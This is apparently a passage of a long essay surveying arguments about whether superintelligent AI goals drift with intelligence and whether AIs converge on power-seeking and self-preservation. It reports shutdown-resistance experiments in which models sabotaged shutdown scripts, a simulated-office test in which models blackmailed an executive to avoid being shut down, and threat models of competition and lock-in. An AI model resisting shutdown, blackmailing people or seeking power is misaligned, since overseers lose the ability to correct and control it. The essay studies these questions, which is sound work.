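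Petersen then argues that a coherent agent cooperates with its future selves. Software can copy and alter itself, so a machine would see no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on its project. Looking backwards, it would also see itself as carrying on the project of its designers, who wanted paperclips for holding paper. The designers inherited projects from other people, and there is no sharp line between all these people's goals either. The machine would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

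The backward step, from descendants to makers, looks weak to me. A paperclip maximiser has an obvious reason to want its descendants to share its goal, since they will then make more paperclips, but it has no similar reason to adopt its makers' goals. People who learn why they evolved a taste for sugar don't usually adopt reproductive success as their goal. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent. He also makes an exception for goals precise enough to need no interpretation, such as maximising the number of objects of a certain alloy, shape and size. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020), a later paper, still lists how any system could learn its final values as a problem to solve.

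Even so, part of his argument holds up. If a goal leaves questions open, the machine has to settle them, and a more intelligent machine may settle them differently. Häggström suggests that people revise their goals so much because they have so little insight into what they want. Reflection may well change the goals of a machine that also lacks this insight, but a machine that has one precise goal has much less to reflect on.

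### Changing concepts

Petersen's machine only has to fill in the details of its goal. A worse problem arises if a machine learns that the world doesn't contain quite the kind of thing its goal is about. Jessica Taylor, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this problem as one of her main arguments in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. The title extends the geometrical metaphor, in which "orthogonal" means that goals have nothing to do with intelligence and "diagonal" means that all goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor thinks the truth is oblique, meaning that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't lead all agents to the same ones.

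An agent that scores outcomes with a utility function uses its model of the world to represent them. As the agent learns, it may replace that model with a better one that lacks some of the old categories. It then has to decide what its goal means in the new terms.

One of Taylor's examples of such a change is the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's. Suppose a machine wants bells in London and New York to ring at the same moment. In Newton's physics, everyone would agree on whether they did, but in Einstein's, observers moving relative to each other can disagree without either being wrong. The difference is trivial for these bells, since passengers flying between the two cities would disagree with people on the ground by about 15 billionths of a second. But suppose the machine later installs bells on two space stations four light years apart. If the bells rang together by the stations'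 own clocks, the crew of a ship travelling from one to the other at half the speed of light would place the two sounds about 2.3 years apart. The machine's original goal doesn't specify whose "same moment" counts, so the machine has to choose.

Taylor thinks paperclips would have a similar problem, because they are a natural category for a mind at about the human level but a less natural one for a mind that thinks about the world in terms of more fundamental physics.

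The machine could keep its interest in bells by adopting the stations' clocks as its standard. One commenter on Taylor's essay argues that arbitrarily intelligent agents could still have any coherent goal, as long as the goal was stated in terms that closely match reality. Another hopes for a general procedure that would translate an agent's goals from any set of concepts to the next. Taylor replies that this would be easy if each new theory agreed with the old one and only added detail, but that physics hasn't developed that way. An agent could try to choose the translation that distorted its old goal least, but it would need a way to measure distortion, and she thinks that choosing one would be more like a preference than a matter of rationality.

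She has a second argument, which she considers weaker, that beliefs and values are hard to separate even in theory. Imagine a woman deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who thinks rain and sun equally likely:

| | Value if it rains | Value if it's sunny | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes umbrella | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Leaves it at home | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Suppose a woman thinks rain and sun are equally likely. Taking her umbrella is worth 6 to her if it rains and 2 if it's sunny, an average of 4. Leaving it at home is worth 5 on average, so she leaves it. Her brother thinks rain is twice as likely as sun, but cares only half as much as she does about everything that happens on rainy days. For him, taking the umbrella is worth 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2, or about 2.7, and leaving it is worth about 3.3. Each of his totals is two-thirds of hers, so he would make the same choice as her whatever the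 options were. Someone who watched only their choices couldn't tell whether they differed in both beliefs and values or not at all. Taylor concludes that if beliefs change with intelligence, we should be wary of assuming that values stay the same.

That seems too quick, because two things that are hard to tell apart from outside can still be separate inside. A programmer who could read the code of the two agents in the workshop could easily find which one wanted staples. Taylor's better point is that nobody has shown that advanced minds will have such tidy code. She also notes that unintelligent agents tend to have inconsistent preferences, which others can exploit, and that highly intelligent agents should have more consistent ones. But consistency limits the form of an agent's values, so it would rule out the man who ignores future Tuesdays before it ruled out a steady desire for paperclips.

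Nobody knows how much values change. Taylor's "very intuitive" guess is that the line is only 3 degrees from the diagonal, though she adds that it's unclear what question this answers. A commenter suspects it's more like 60 degrees. Taylor does not conclude that superintelligences will be good, and she doubts that anyone could align one with people's current values. Her argument doesn't predict what a machine would want after a revolution in its concepts, but it gives forecasters a reason to be careful, because even someone who knew exactly what the machine wanted today might not know what it would want then.

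### Separate parts and trained habits

Whether a system's goal can be separated from its knowledge also depends on how engineers build it. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, meaning that engineers could build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning that a finished AI could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. He argues that runtime orthogonality takes too many resources to be the normal case.

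The first two machines in the workshop are enough to show the difference. Suppose an agent has a separate world model, reward function and planner. The world model predicts that machine 1 makes 10 clips or 1 staple and machine 2 makes 2 clips or 9 staples. The reward function scores these results, and the planner compares the scores. When the reward function counts clips, the planner picks machine 1. If an engineer replaces the reward function with one that counts staples, the predictions stay the same, but the planner picks machine 2. The agent has a new goal and plans just as well as before.

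Suppose the engineer instead trains a neural network by trial and error, rewarding it for clips, until it goes straight to machine 1. Such a network is called a policy because it turns what the agent observes directly into an action. It doesn't predict results and score them, so there is no separate reward function to replace. If the owner later wants staples, the engineer will have to train the network again. Otherwise it will keep going to machine 1 and make one staple when it could have made nine. It may never have learned how many staples machine 2 makes, since that didn't affect its reward.

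Engineers accept this because planning takes a lot of computation. An agent that chooses among three actions at each of ten steps has 3^10, or 59,049, possible sequences to consider. A trained policy only needs to run its network ten times, because the planning was, in effect, done during training. Millidge describes a range of designs between the two extremes, with more flexible designs requiring more computation, and places both humans and powerful neural networks somewhere in the middle.

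Several commenters objected that the orthogonality thesis had always been about design, and Millidge accepted that he needed a better name for his subject. His argument doesn't contradict Bostrom's, since the engineer could have trained the network on staples from the start and it would have been equally good at making them. But it does imply that engineers can't count on correcting a capable system by changing one component, because the system's goal may be spread through everything it has learned.

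This can be good or bad for people. One commenter points out that a system trained to chat may be easy to align with friendly conversation and hard to turn into a power-seeker, while the reverse may be true of a system trained to win long strategic games. Another commenter notes that language models are more flexible than Millidge's account of trained policies suggests, because they can take up any goal that seems plausible given their training text, including most goals a human might have. For example, a user can ask a model to argue for one side of a debate and then for the other, without any retraining.

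Heylighen thinks that separating knowledge from values would be impractical. He argues that the two evolved together in living things, which use values to filter out what is irrelevant. An agent without such filters would have to consider everything. Even a game of chess with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns allows roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world is far less orderly than chess. AI researchers call this the frame problem. Heylighen argues that language models avoid it by going straight to the continuations that their training makes plausible, which reflect what human authors found both true and acceptable.

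Heylighen argues convincingly that intelligent agents need filters, but he doesn't show that those filters must reflect humane values. Chess programs avoid examining 10^88 sequences of moves by estimating which positions are promising, and those estimates serve only the goal of winning. An AI that makes paperclips could similarly learn to pay attention to wire, electricity and anyone likely to interfere, and to ignore things that don't affect production, such as poetry. Heylighen doubts that an agent obsessed with one goal could be flexible enough to cope outside a small niche. He might be right, but he would need to show that a filter built around paperclips fails where a broader set of values succeeds.

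He does expect language models to give ethical answers by default, because they learn from human text. Such answers are therefore not evidence that intelligence makes a system ethical. He thinks a system that learned equally well from something other than human writing would absorb other values.

### Competition

Taylor credits much of her thinking to the philosopher Nick Land, who goes further than she does. Other writers treat self-preservation, resources and greater intelligence as means to an agent's other goals. Land thinks that under competition these means become ends, and that intelligence is the most important because it improves all the others. On his "diagonal" view, minds that keep improving themselves tend towards wanting more intelligence for its own sake.

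*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that a superintelligent paperclip-maker would tend to lose to agents that valued intelligence directly. The paperclip-maker would have to preserve its concept of a paperclip through every change in its understanding of physics, and keep caring about paperclips after learning that it wanted them only because of an accident of training. It would also have to refuse changes to its motives that would make it more competitive, and hold off rivals that had none of these burdens.

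The author accepts the objection that a paperclip maker can value intelligence as a means, since it could spend a million years doing science and building computers and make its paperclips afterwards. But the author argues that selection also favors agents whose motives stay coherent through repeated upheavals, and that a goal like making paperclips is a handicap in this respect, even if a small one.

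A small handicap matters more over many rounds of competition than in a single contest. In Christiano's example of two projects competing to take over the world, a 5 per cent handicap made little difference, because there was only one contest and luck played a large part. Suppose instead that two populations of agents start at the same size, and that one doubles in each generation while the other grows by a factor of 1.9, which is 5 per cent less. After 50 generations the slower population makes up about 7 per cent of the total, and after 100 generations about 0.6 per cent. So the selection argument works only if the competition has many rounds and the handicap doesn't shrink as clip-makers get better at managing it.

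The author lists some findings that would count against the argument:

- increasingly capable models perfectly preserve their literal training targets through major changes in their concepts;
- systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping more options open;
- in complex environments, agents that optimise for intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow goals;
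- reflection doesn't tend to unsettle parochial goals, in people or in AIs.

It is useful to have these written down, but some are better tests than others. The first is weak because almost any drift from a training target would satisfy it, including drift towards something unrelated to intelligence. The fourth has the same weakness. The third is the most useful because researchers could simulate such competitions, though the result might depend on how long they ran them and whether one agent could eliminate the rest early. One reader who found the argument plausible had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on.

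The author also says that the view would be much less comforting if one system fixed a simple goal in place before competition had time to take effect. The author calls this lock-in objection the crux. A clip-maker needs to win only one contest if it can then prevent any others. The author replies that even after taking over the world, the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for threats it couldn't fully predict.

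This shows that the winner would have to stay clever, but not that it would stop wanting paperclips, because a system that wants paperclips has good reason to do those jobs well in order to make them. The essay's better point is that real neural networks are messy and may not protect their goals perfectly. The force of that point depends on whether a superintelligent system could learn to keep its goals from drifting, which nobody knows.

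Competition may also not favour intelligence as much as Land supposes. One commenter points to ants, which have been very successful because they fit their surroundings closely. Software agents that could copy themselves with very few resources, mutate quickly and take useful tricks from each other might outnumber and beat a few brilliant rivals. The author replies that ants aren't competing with people to run the world, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that every major ability that general intelligence brings also brings a way to cause a catastrophe, in artificial minds as much as in biological ones. If so, agents that kept making themselves more intelligent might be the most likely to destroy themselves.

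Several readers complained that the essay attacks a thesis few people hold. They argued that even the strong form of the thesis is about designing agents, not a claim that all goals are equally likely to emerge from competition, which they consider obviously false. That seems right as a reading of the definitions. But people do use the thesis to support expectations about real systems, a practice that *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes, and the essay raises a reasonable objection to that use. Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence will want something as arbitrary as paperclips should give some explanation of how that goal would survive training and whatever comes after.

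For now, developers and customers decide which AI systems survive, and they mostly choose the ones that are useful to them. Land's argument would apply more directly to AIs that had to secure their own computers and electricity against rivals. The essay's author doesn't expect agents that won such a contest to care about people, and thinks a real superintelligence might be "utterly indifferent to whether we survive".

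## Sub-goals that follow from intelligence under almost any goal

We may be able to predict some of the steps an intelligent machine will take towards its goal without knowing what the goal is. In the workshop, for example, two good planners both wanted wire, one to make clips and the other to make staples. Bostrom argues more generally that certain instrumental goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. He expects such predictions to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

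The thesis matters for safety because it suggests that a machine with a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people while that produced the most digits, then turn against them once it expected to calculate more without them.

### The list and its exceptions

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, traces the idea to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who reasoned from microeconomics that any efficient goal-directed system would try to avoid shutdown, protect its goal from changes, make itself more efficient and acquire resources. For example, a chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stay on, since it can't win if someone switches it off during the game. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge that the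 machine feels and might struggle to resist. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom's list is similar, but he pays more attention to the exceptions. He begins with survival. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then. It doesn't have to value survival for its own sake, as people usually do, and a program that can copy itself may not value the survival of any one copy.

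Bostrom thinks that keeping its goals is a more basic aim for such a program than surviving. A paperclip maximiser that stopped wanting paperclips would probably make fewer of them, so it has a reason now to prevent the change. But an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises if others could inspect its goals and would then trust it. It might also drop part of a complicated goal if storing that part took more memory than it was worth. People sometimes change their goals on purpose too, as when someone who doesn't much like children decides to have one, expecting to love it.

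Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Even if they are right, an agent that uses its present goal to choose between possible futures will usually prefer one in which it still has that goal.

Better thinking and better technology are also on Bostrom's list, since both help an agent get more of what it wants. But they have drawbacks, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need to be clever itself. An agent can also stop needing some of its intelligence. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. New technology can also work against an agent's goals, and the hand-loom weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have been acting in their own interests.

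The last sub-goal is acquiring resources. With good enough technology, an agent could use matter, energy and computing power for almost any purpose. Even a modest goal might not limit how much it would use. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue unless checking had some downside or it had something better to do. Bostrom accepts that an agent may have little reason to seek resources if they are hard to gather or rivals already hold them.

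### The three-in-four example

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the world as a set of states with possible moves between them, and a goal as a list of rewards, one for each state. They keep the states and moves fixed, vary the rewards, and ask which moves are best for most of the resulting goals. They assume an ideal agent that always finds the plan with the most reward.

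Suppose a household robot can either let its owner switch it off permanently or stay on and choose one of three permanent jobs: sorting the post, watering the plants or counting the spoons. Only the final outcome matters to the robot. Nobody knows what it wants, so we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes at random, independently and from the same distribution (any number between 0 and 1, say). Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best in one case out of four and staying on is best in the other three.

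Turner and colleagues get their result by counting rearrangements. Any four different rewards, such as 9, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, so the robot accepts shutdown in six cases and avoids it in eighteen. If staying on led to *n* outcomes, the robot would avoid shutdown in *n*/(*n* + 1) of cases, which is 99 per cent for 99 outcomes.

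Staying on is usually the best choice for the robot in this example only because it leaves more outcomes available. The robot has no fear of death, and staying on has no value in itself. Turner and colleagues therefore reject the suggestion that worries about power-seeking AI come only from anthropomorphism. They find the same pattern in the video game Pac-Man. Under most rewards that could replace the game's usual scoring, the player still does best by avoiding the ghosts, because death leads to a single final screen while survival leaves thousands of possibilities open.

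### Why a trained agent is not a random draw

The figure of three in four comes from how we drew the rewards. Suppose the manufacturer trains the robot to stop on request, so that shutdown is always worth 0.9 to it, while the other three rewards are still random numbers between 0 and 1. Shutdown is now best whenever the other three are all below 0.9, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. The robot stays on in only about 27 per cent of cases, although it is just as intelligent as before and has the same options. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage a harmful kind of power-seeking.

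The figure also depends on what we count as an outcome. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If our robot could choose among six dreams, there would be nine outcomes, and with random rewards it would go to Dreamland in six cases out of nine. If we take that prediction seriously, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. If a clever robot would instead see that all six dreams are much like being off, counting outcomes was a poor way to predict its behavior. Thorstad is more sympathetic to the second answer.

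As a human comparison, he says he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He could do many other terrible things to her, so randomly shuffling his values would probably leave him favouring a crime. But this doesn't show that he could easily have become a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn. Similarly, an AI's values come from training, even if that training is imperfect.

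Krakovna and Kramar offer the best reply to this objection in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They point out that training determines what an agent does in the situations it meets during training, but that several goals may fit that behaviour. In the game CoinRun, for instance, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. The training rewards fitted two goals equally well, getting the coin and reaching the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

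Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent's goal is a random draw from all the goals that fit its training. They prove that in a new situation, from which the agent can't return to any state it knew in training, it will avoid shutdown for at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of those goals. *n* is the number of states that the agent could visit often enough to outweigh a single reward for shutting down.

But their proof treats the shutdown state as unfamiliar too. An agent that has often practised stopping on request doesn't meet that condition. It might still fail to stop in a very different situation, but the theorem doesn't show how likely that is. The proof also assumes that the agent's goal is drawn at random from those that fit the training data, which is doubtful because training methods may favour some of these goals over others. Krakovna and Kramar list this assumption among the simplifications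 they would like later work to examine.

### How much the thesis predicts

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow assumes that an AI's desires are random and still questions the thesis. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to make that much because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, a superintelligent agent that wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk by stopping to gather resources or improve its mind.

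Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible ones. She can care about her acts as well as their outcomes. If Sia faces a single choice between two acts, her desires are as likely to favour one as the other, even if one is seizing every computer on Earth and the other is dancing the Macarena. But when she has more options, or further choices to come, Gallow finds that she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to choose acts that allow for more choices later.

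Sia is biased towards keeping her desires because keeping them leaves more results open to her. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that would make her choose *a*. The three possible results are keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If her present desires are equally likely to rank any of these first, she will keep them in two cases out of three.

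The household robot shows the bias towards more choices. If staying on had led to only one outcome, it would have had an even chance of avoiding shutdown. But Gallow points out that having more choices later doesn't always improve the chance of survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If she makes a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to pull the trigger than to play safe, because far more of the possible plans begin with pulling the trigger.

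Tarsney finds more truth in the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about or, more precisely, the range of probabilities it can give them. If one of two options would let an agent do everything the other would and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. Survival is usually such an option, because a living agent can generally stay inactive, as a dead one would, but can also act.

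Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of options and predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose. His proof covers three or more outcomes, and an example with four shows how it works. On one path, the agent can rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. On the other, it can raise the chance of one outcome to a half and leave each of the others with a sixth. The table gives the agent's chance of an outcome it likes.

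| | Rule one out | Favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes three of the four outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent that likes only one | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please does better by ruling out the one bad outcome, and one that is hard to please by favouring the one good outcome. Without knowing anything about the agent's goals, we can't say which path gives it more useful power or which it will probably take.

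This difficulty mostly disappears for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, few other positions would serve its goals as well. Tarsney expects most agents to find such power tempting unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt would require them to give up too much. The thesis is less predictive in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it is very risky.

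An agent can gain power without leaving others with less. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so accommodating that any of them could get any topping just by asking. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. But if a machine's goals conflicted with people's, it could be sure of achieving its own only if people couldn't stop it. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals or goals that conflict with ours.

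### What self-preservation shows about motives

A machine with no fear of death may still resist shutdown because it has an unfinished task, so resistance is only weak evidence of fear. Suppose that 90 per cent of machines with a human-like fear of death would resist, as would 80 per cent of machines with only a task to finish. Someone who initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a machine had this fear should raise that estimate to only about 11 per cent after seeing it resist.

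Observers can learn more about why a machine resists being shut down by changing the circumstances. A machine that stays on only to finish its work has no reason to resist once the work is done, or if a better machine will take over. One that valued its own survival, as people do, would still have a reason.

Researchers have begun to run such tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses the most comprehensive one, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and, partway through, warned each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and continued in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the researchers had asked the models to complete a task and had given them no reason to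 think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but was still 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 per cent when they added that this instruction took priority over all others. But Chin reports that Grok 4 interfered about 90 per cent of the time under a strongly worded instruction, so its behaviour may depend heavily on details of the set-up.

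Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the test with three models and explained how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were about to be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, although this would be unlikely to reassure a system that feared dying. But Chin reports that Palisade Research, which ran the original test, saw more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. Persistence on a task would fit both results, because a more capable replacement could finish the work, while a model that never ran again could not. However, neither group's result settles whether the models resisted to preserve themselves or to finish the task.

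A better-known experiment by Anthropic in 2025 placed sixteen models from several companies in a simulated office, where they handled a fictional firm's email. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and learned an embarrassing secret about him. Several models threatened to reveal the secret unless he cancelled the shutdown. Telling the models not to do this made it less common but did not eliminate it. The researchers had removed less harmful ways for the models to achieve their goals, and said they had not seen such behaviour in real use. But Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the situation as real, so good behaviour in an obvious test may be weak evidence of how a model would behave in real use.

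Palisade suggests that training may have made the models too persistent. Developers often reward models for correct final answers in maths and programming, and this may teach them to work around any obstacle, including a shutdown notice.

The models may also be imitating their training text, which contains many stories about machines that turn against their makers. Chin describes a May 2026 study in which Anthropic trained Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AIs, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The drop fits the idea of imitation, but it doesn't show how much the stories contributed, because the training also included the principles. More recent Claude models have scored at or near zero on the original blackmail test.

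Chin suspects that the tendency behind the blackmail is still there and will show up in other ways. He cites later tests in which Anthropic's researchers saw models secretly tamper with code and help a user commit fraud. These are serious failures, but helping a user commit fraud doesn't help keep a model running, so it is weak evidence of a lasting motive for self-preservation.

The differences between companies' models are more informative. In an early version of the shutdown test, with no instruction to comply, o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 runs out of 100, while the Claude and Gemini models almost always let it run. The three models that resisted shutdown most often in the larger test were also the three most capable, which may be significant, but they came from only two companies. Chin concludes that the differences come from the companies' training choices. If so, how a developer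 trained a model is a better guide to whether it will resist shutdown than how intelligent the model is.

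## Where human motives come from, and what AI lacks without that source

The idea that a human and an AI might have only intelligence in common assumes that intelligence can exist without human motives. One reason to believe this is that learning and wanting seem to depend on largely different machinery in the brain. Most of the brain learns how the world works. A smaller part, which genes specify in more detail, makes some things feel good and others bad. Engineers could perhaps build a machine that learns in a similar way but has nothing like this smaller part.

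### The learner and its rewards

The engineer Jeff Hawkins presents a popular version of this picture in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). He contrasts the neocortex, an outer layer of the brain found only in mammals, with older parts of the brain that keep animals alive and reproducing. Hawkins expects a pure thinking machine to have no innate goals and to do nothing until someone instructs it, so he worries much less than Bostrom about AI destroying humanity.

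The older brain includes the hypothalamus, a small region near the brain's base. According to *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, some of its cells sense body temperature and help correct it, while others track the concentration of the blood and keep its salt level steady. Other groups of cells there help regulate sleep and sexual, maternal and aggressive behaviour.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, divides the brain by how its parts get their abilities, a scheme that Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses. A learning subsystem acquires its abilities from experience, and a steering subsystem guides it. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain, including the cortex and cerebellum, and its outputs are close to random early in life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, sends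 it signals that work like the rewards in machine learning. In Byrnes's simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem rewards it for burying nuts and a person's brainstem rewards them for gaining status. The two learning subsystems may work in much the same way yet end up doing very different things.

The steering subsystem can also act without the learner. For example, a brainstem circuit makes mice run when a dark shape grows overhead, and this response has to work the first time a hawk appears.

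Byrnes thinks Hawkins is wrong to describe a new brain sitting on top of an old one. The earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had a simple forerunner of the cortex, so learning and steering have developed side by side. Byrnes also objects that a learner with no built-in rewards has no way to tell that making friends is good and lion attacks are bad, rather than the reverse. Hawkins accepts part of this, since *A Thousand Brains* says a useful AI would need some equivalent of the old brain. But then the claim that a pure thinking machine would want nothing is not very reassuring, because nobody would build one and leave it without motives. Byrnes would like to give a machine a drive to do whatever its supervisor wants, but says no one knows how.

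He expects any capable learner to need at least one human-like drive, curiosity, early in its training. *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain* similarly suggests that an innate motivation to explore, which involves the hypothalamus, helps young animals teach themselves. Later, a machine could seek out new information simply because doing so had proved useful.

Byrnes doesn't think general intelligence requires the social instincts behind love, guilt and a sense of fairness. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can plan well and answer questions about what is honourable without caring about the answers. Their existence is decent evidence that someone can be intelligent despite very unusual social instincts, but weaker evidence that intelligence could develop without any, because sociopaths still grow up among other people and, as Byrnes notes, still find people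 more interesting than objects.

### One premise, two opposite conclusions

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article, that people needn't fear a machine takeover because intelligence is separate from motives. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal dominate others but don't make it want to. They suggest that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors win status and reproduce. In their view, AI systems never went through natural selection, so they didn't need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

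Yudkowsky starts from the same premise but is much less reassured. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, he draws human minds as a tiny dot in a vast space of possible minds, much as Bostrom draws them as a small cluster. He thinks the term "AI" is about as informative as a name for everything except ducks. He adds that any two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, whose cells share an ancient molecular machine for producing energy.

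He supports this by counting possible descriptions of minds. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion possible descriptions a trillion bits long, so a claim about all minds that can be described in a trillion bits or fewer has an enormous number of chances to be false, while a claim that at least one such mind has some property has just as many chances to be true. He concludes that people should avoid saying that all minds do something or that none do.

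The number of possible minds is a good reason for caution, but it can't refute any particular generalisation about them. "No mind can finish listing the prime numbers" has as many chances to be false as any other claim about all minds, yet it's true of every one because the list never ends. One commenter also objects to the petunia comparison, on the grounds that a shared component is weak evidence of overall similarity. Every English document uses the word "the", but that doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a Russian play.

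If human motives are particular to human minds, that includes compassion as well as the urge to dominate. Byrnes lists altruism, love and remorse among the drives that an AI would lack unless someone worked out how to build them in. Zador and LeCun mention only the loss of the drives that make people dangerous, which is as selective as mentioning only the loss of kindness. An AI without an evolutionary history lacks one source of both kinds of drive, but we can't tell from that what it will do.

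Suppose two companies train the same learning program to negotiate. One rewards the program for the money it wins, and the other rewards it for the total that both sides get.

| Deal | Program gets | Other side gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The first program learns to push for deal A, because 8 is more than 5, and the second learns to offer deal B, because 10 is more than 9. One looks greedy and the other generous, though neither evolved. Predicting which deal a program would go for requires knowing how its company trained it.

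Even that may not be enough, because a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but most people want food, company and respect, and many use contraception. *Instrumental succession* calls reproduction the primary terminal goal of humans, which describes what selection favoured better than what people want. Developers could find a similar gap between what they reward and what their system pursues, as researchers did with the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin.

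Zador and LeCun show that AI systems don't get goals from nature, but it doesn't follow that people will succeed in giving them the goals they intend. This is the main weakness in their argument. They also leave out that a machine might try to stay on because doing so would help it achieve some other goal.

### Dogs, feral cats and software

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI systems do undergo natural selection, and that it will make them selfish. He used three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Members of a population must differ, their differences must cause some to survive and reproduce more than others, and their offspring must inherit those differences. AI models differ, successful ones lead to successors, and the successors keep many of their features.

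In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets these conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Breeders have usually allowed friendly dogs to reproduce and killed the ones that attacked people, so many breeds became meek. Blind selection tends to produce selfish animals because looking after themselves nearly always helps them leave descendants, but when people do the selecting, the result depends on what those people want.

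Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so they are only partly domesticated. An animal that escapes human control altogether has gone feral. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. They stress that this doesn't make the systems safe. An army could breed software for killing, just as some people have bred dogs for viciousness.

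AI may even be easier to tame than a wolf, because developers start with a network that has no instincts to work against. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) notes that thousands of years of breeding haven't removed the survival instinct from farm animals, which still struggle against slaughter. He suggests modeling AI instead on a cow in Douglas Adams's fiction that wants to be eaten.

Hendrycks expects that under commercial and military competition, companies that hand more decisions to their machines will beat those that don't, and that the most effective machines will tend to be deceptive and seek power. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made flying safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. But crashes are obvious, and customers can't punish a company for a dangerous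 tendency that no one has noticed. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that AI can go wrong in many more ways than aircraft and nuclear reactors can, and that engineers understand much less of what happens inside it.

*Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, gives a gloomier assessment. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. According to the paper, even very simple replicating programs reliably develop cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystem scenarios.

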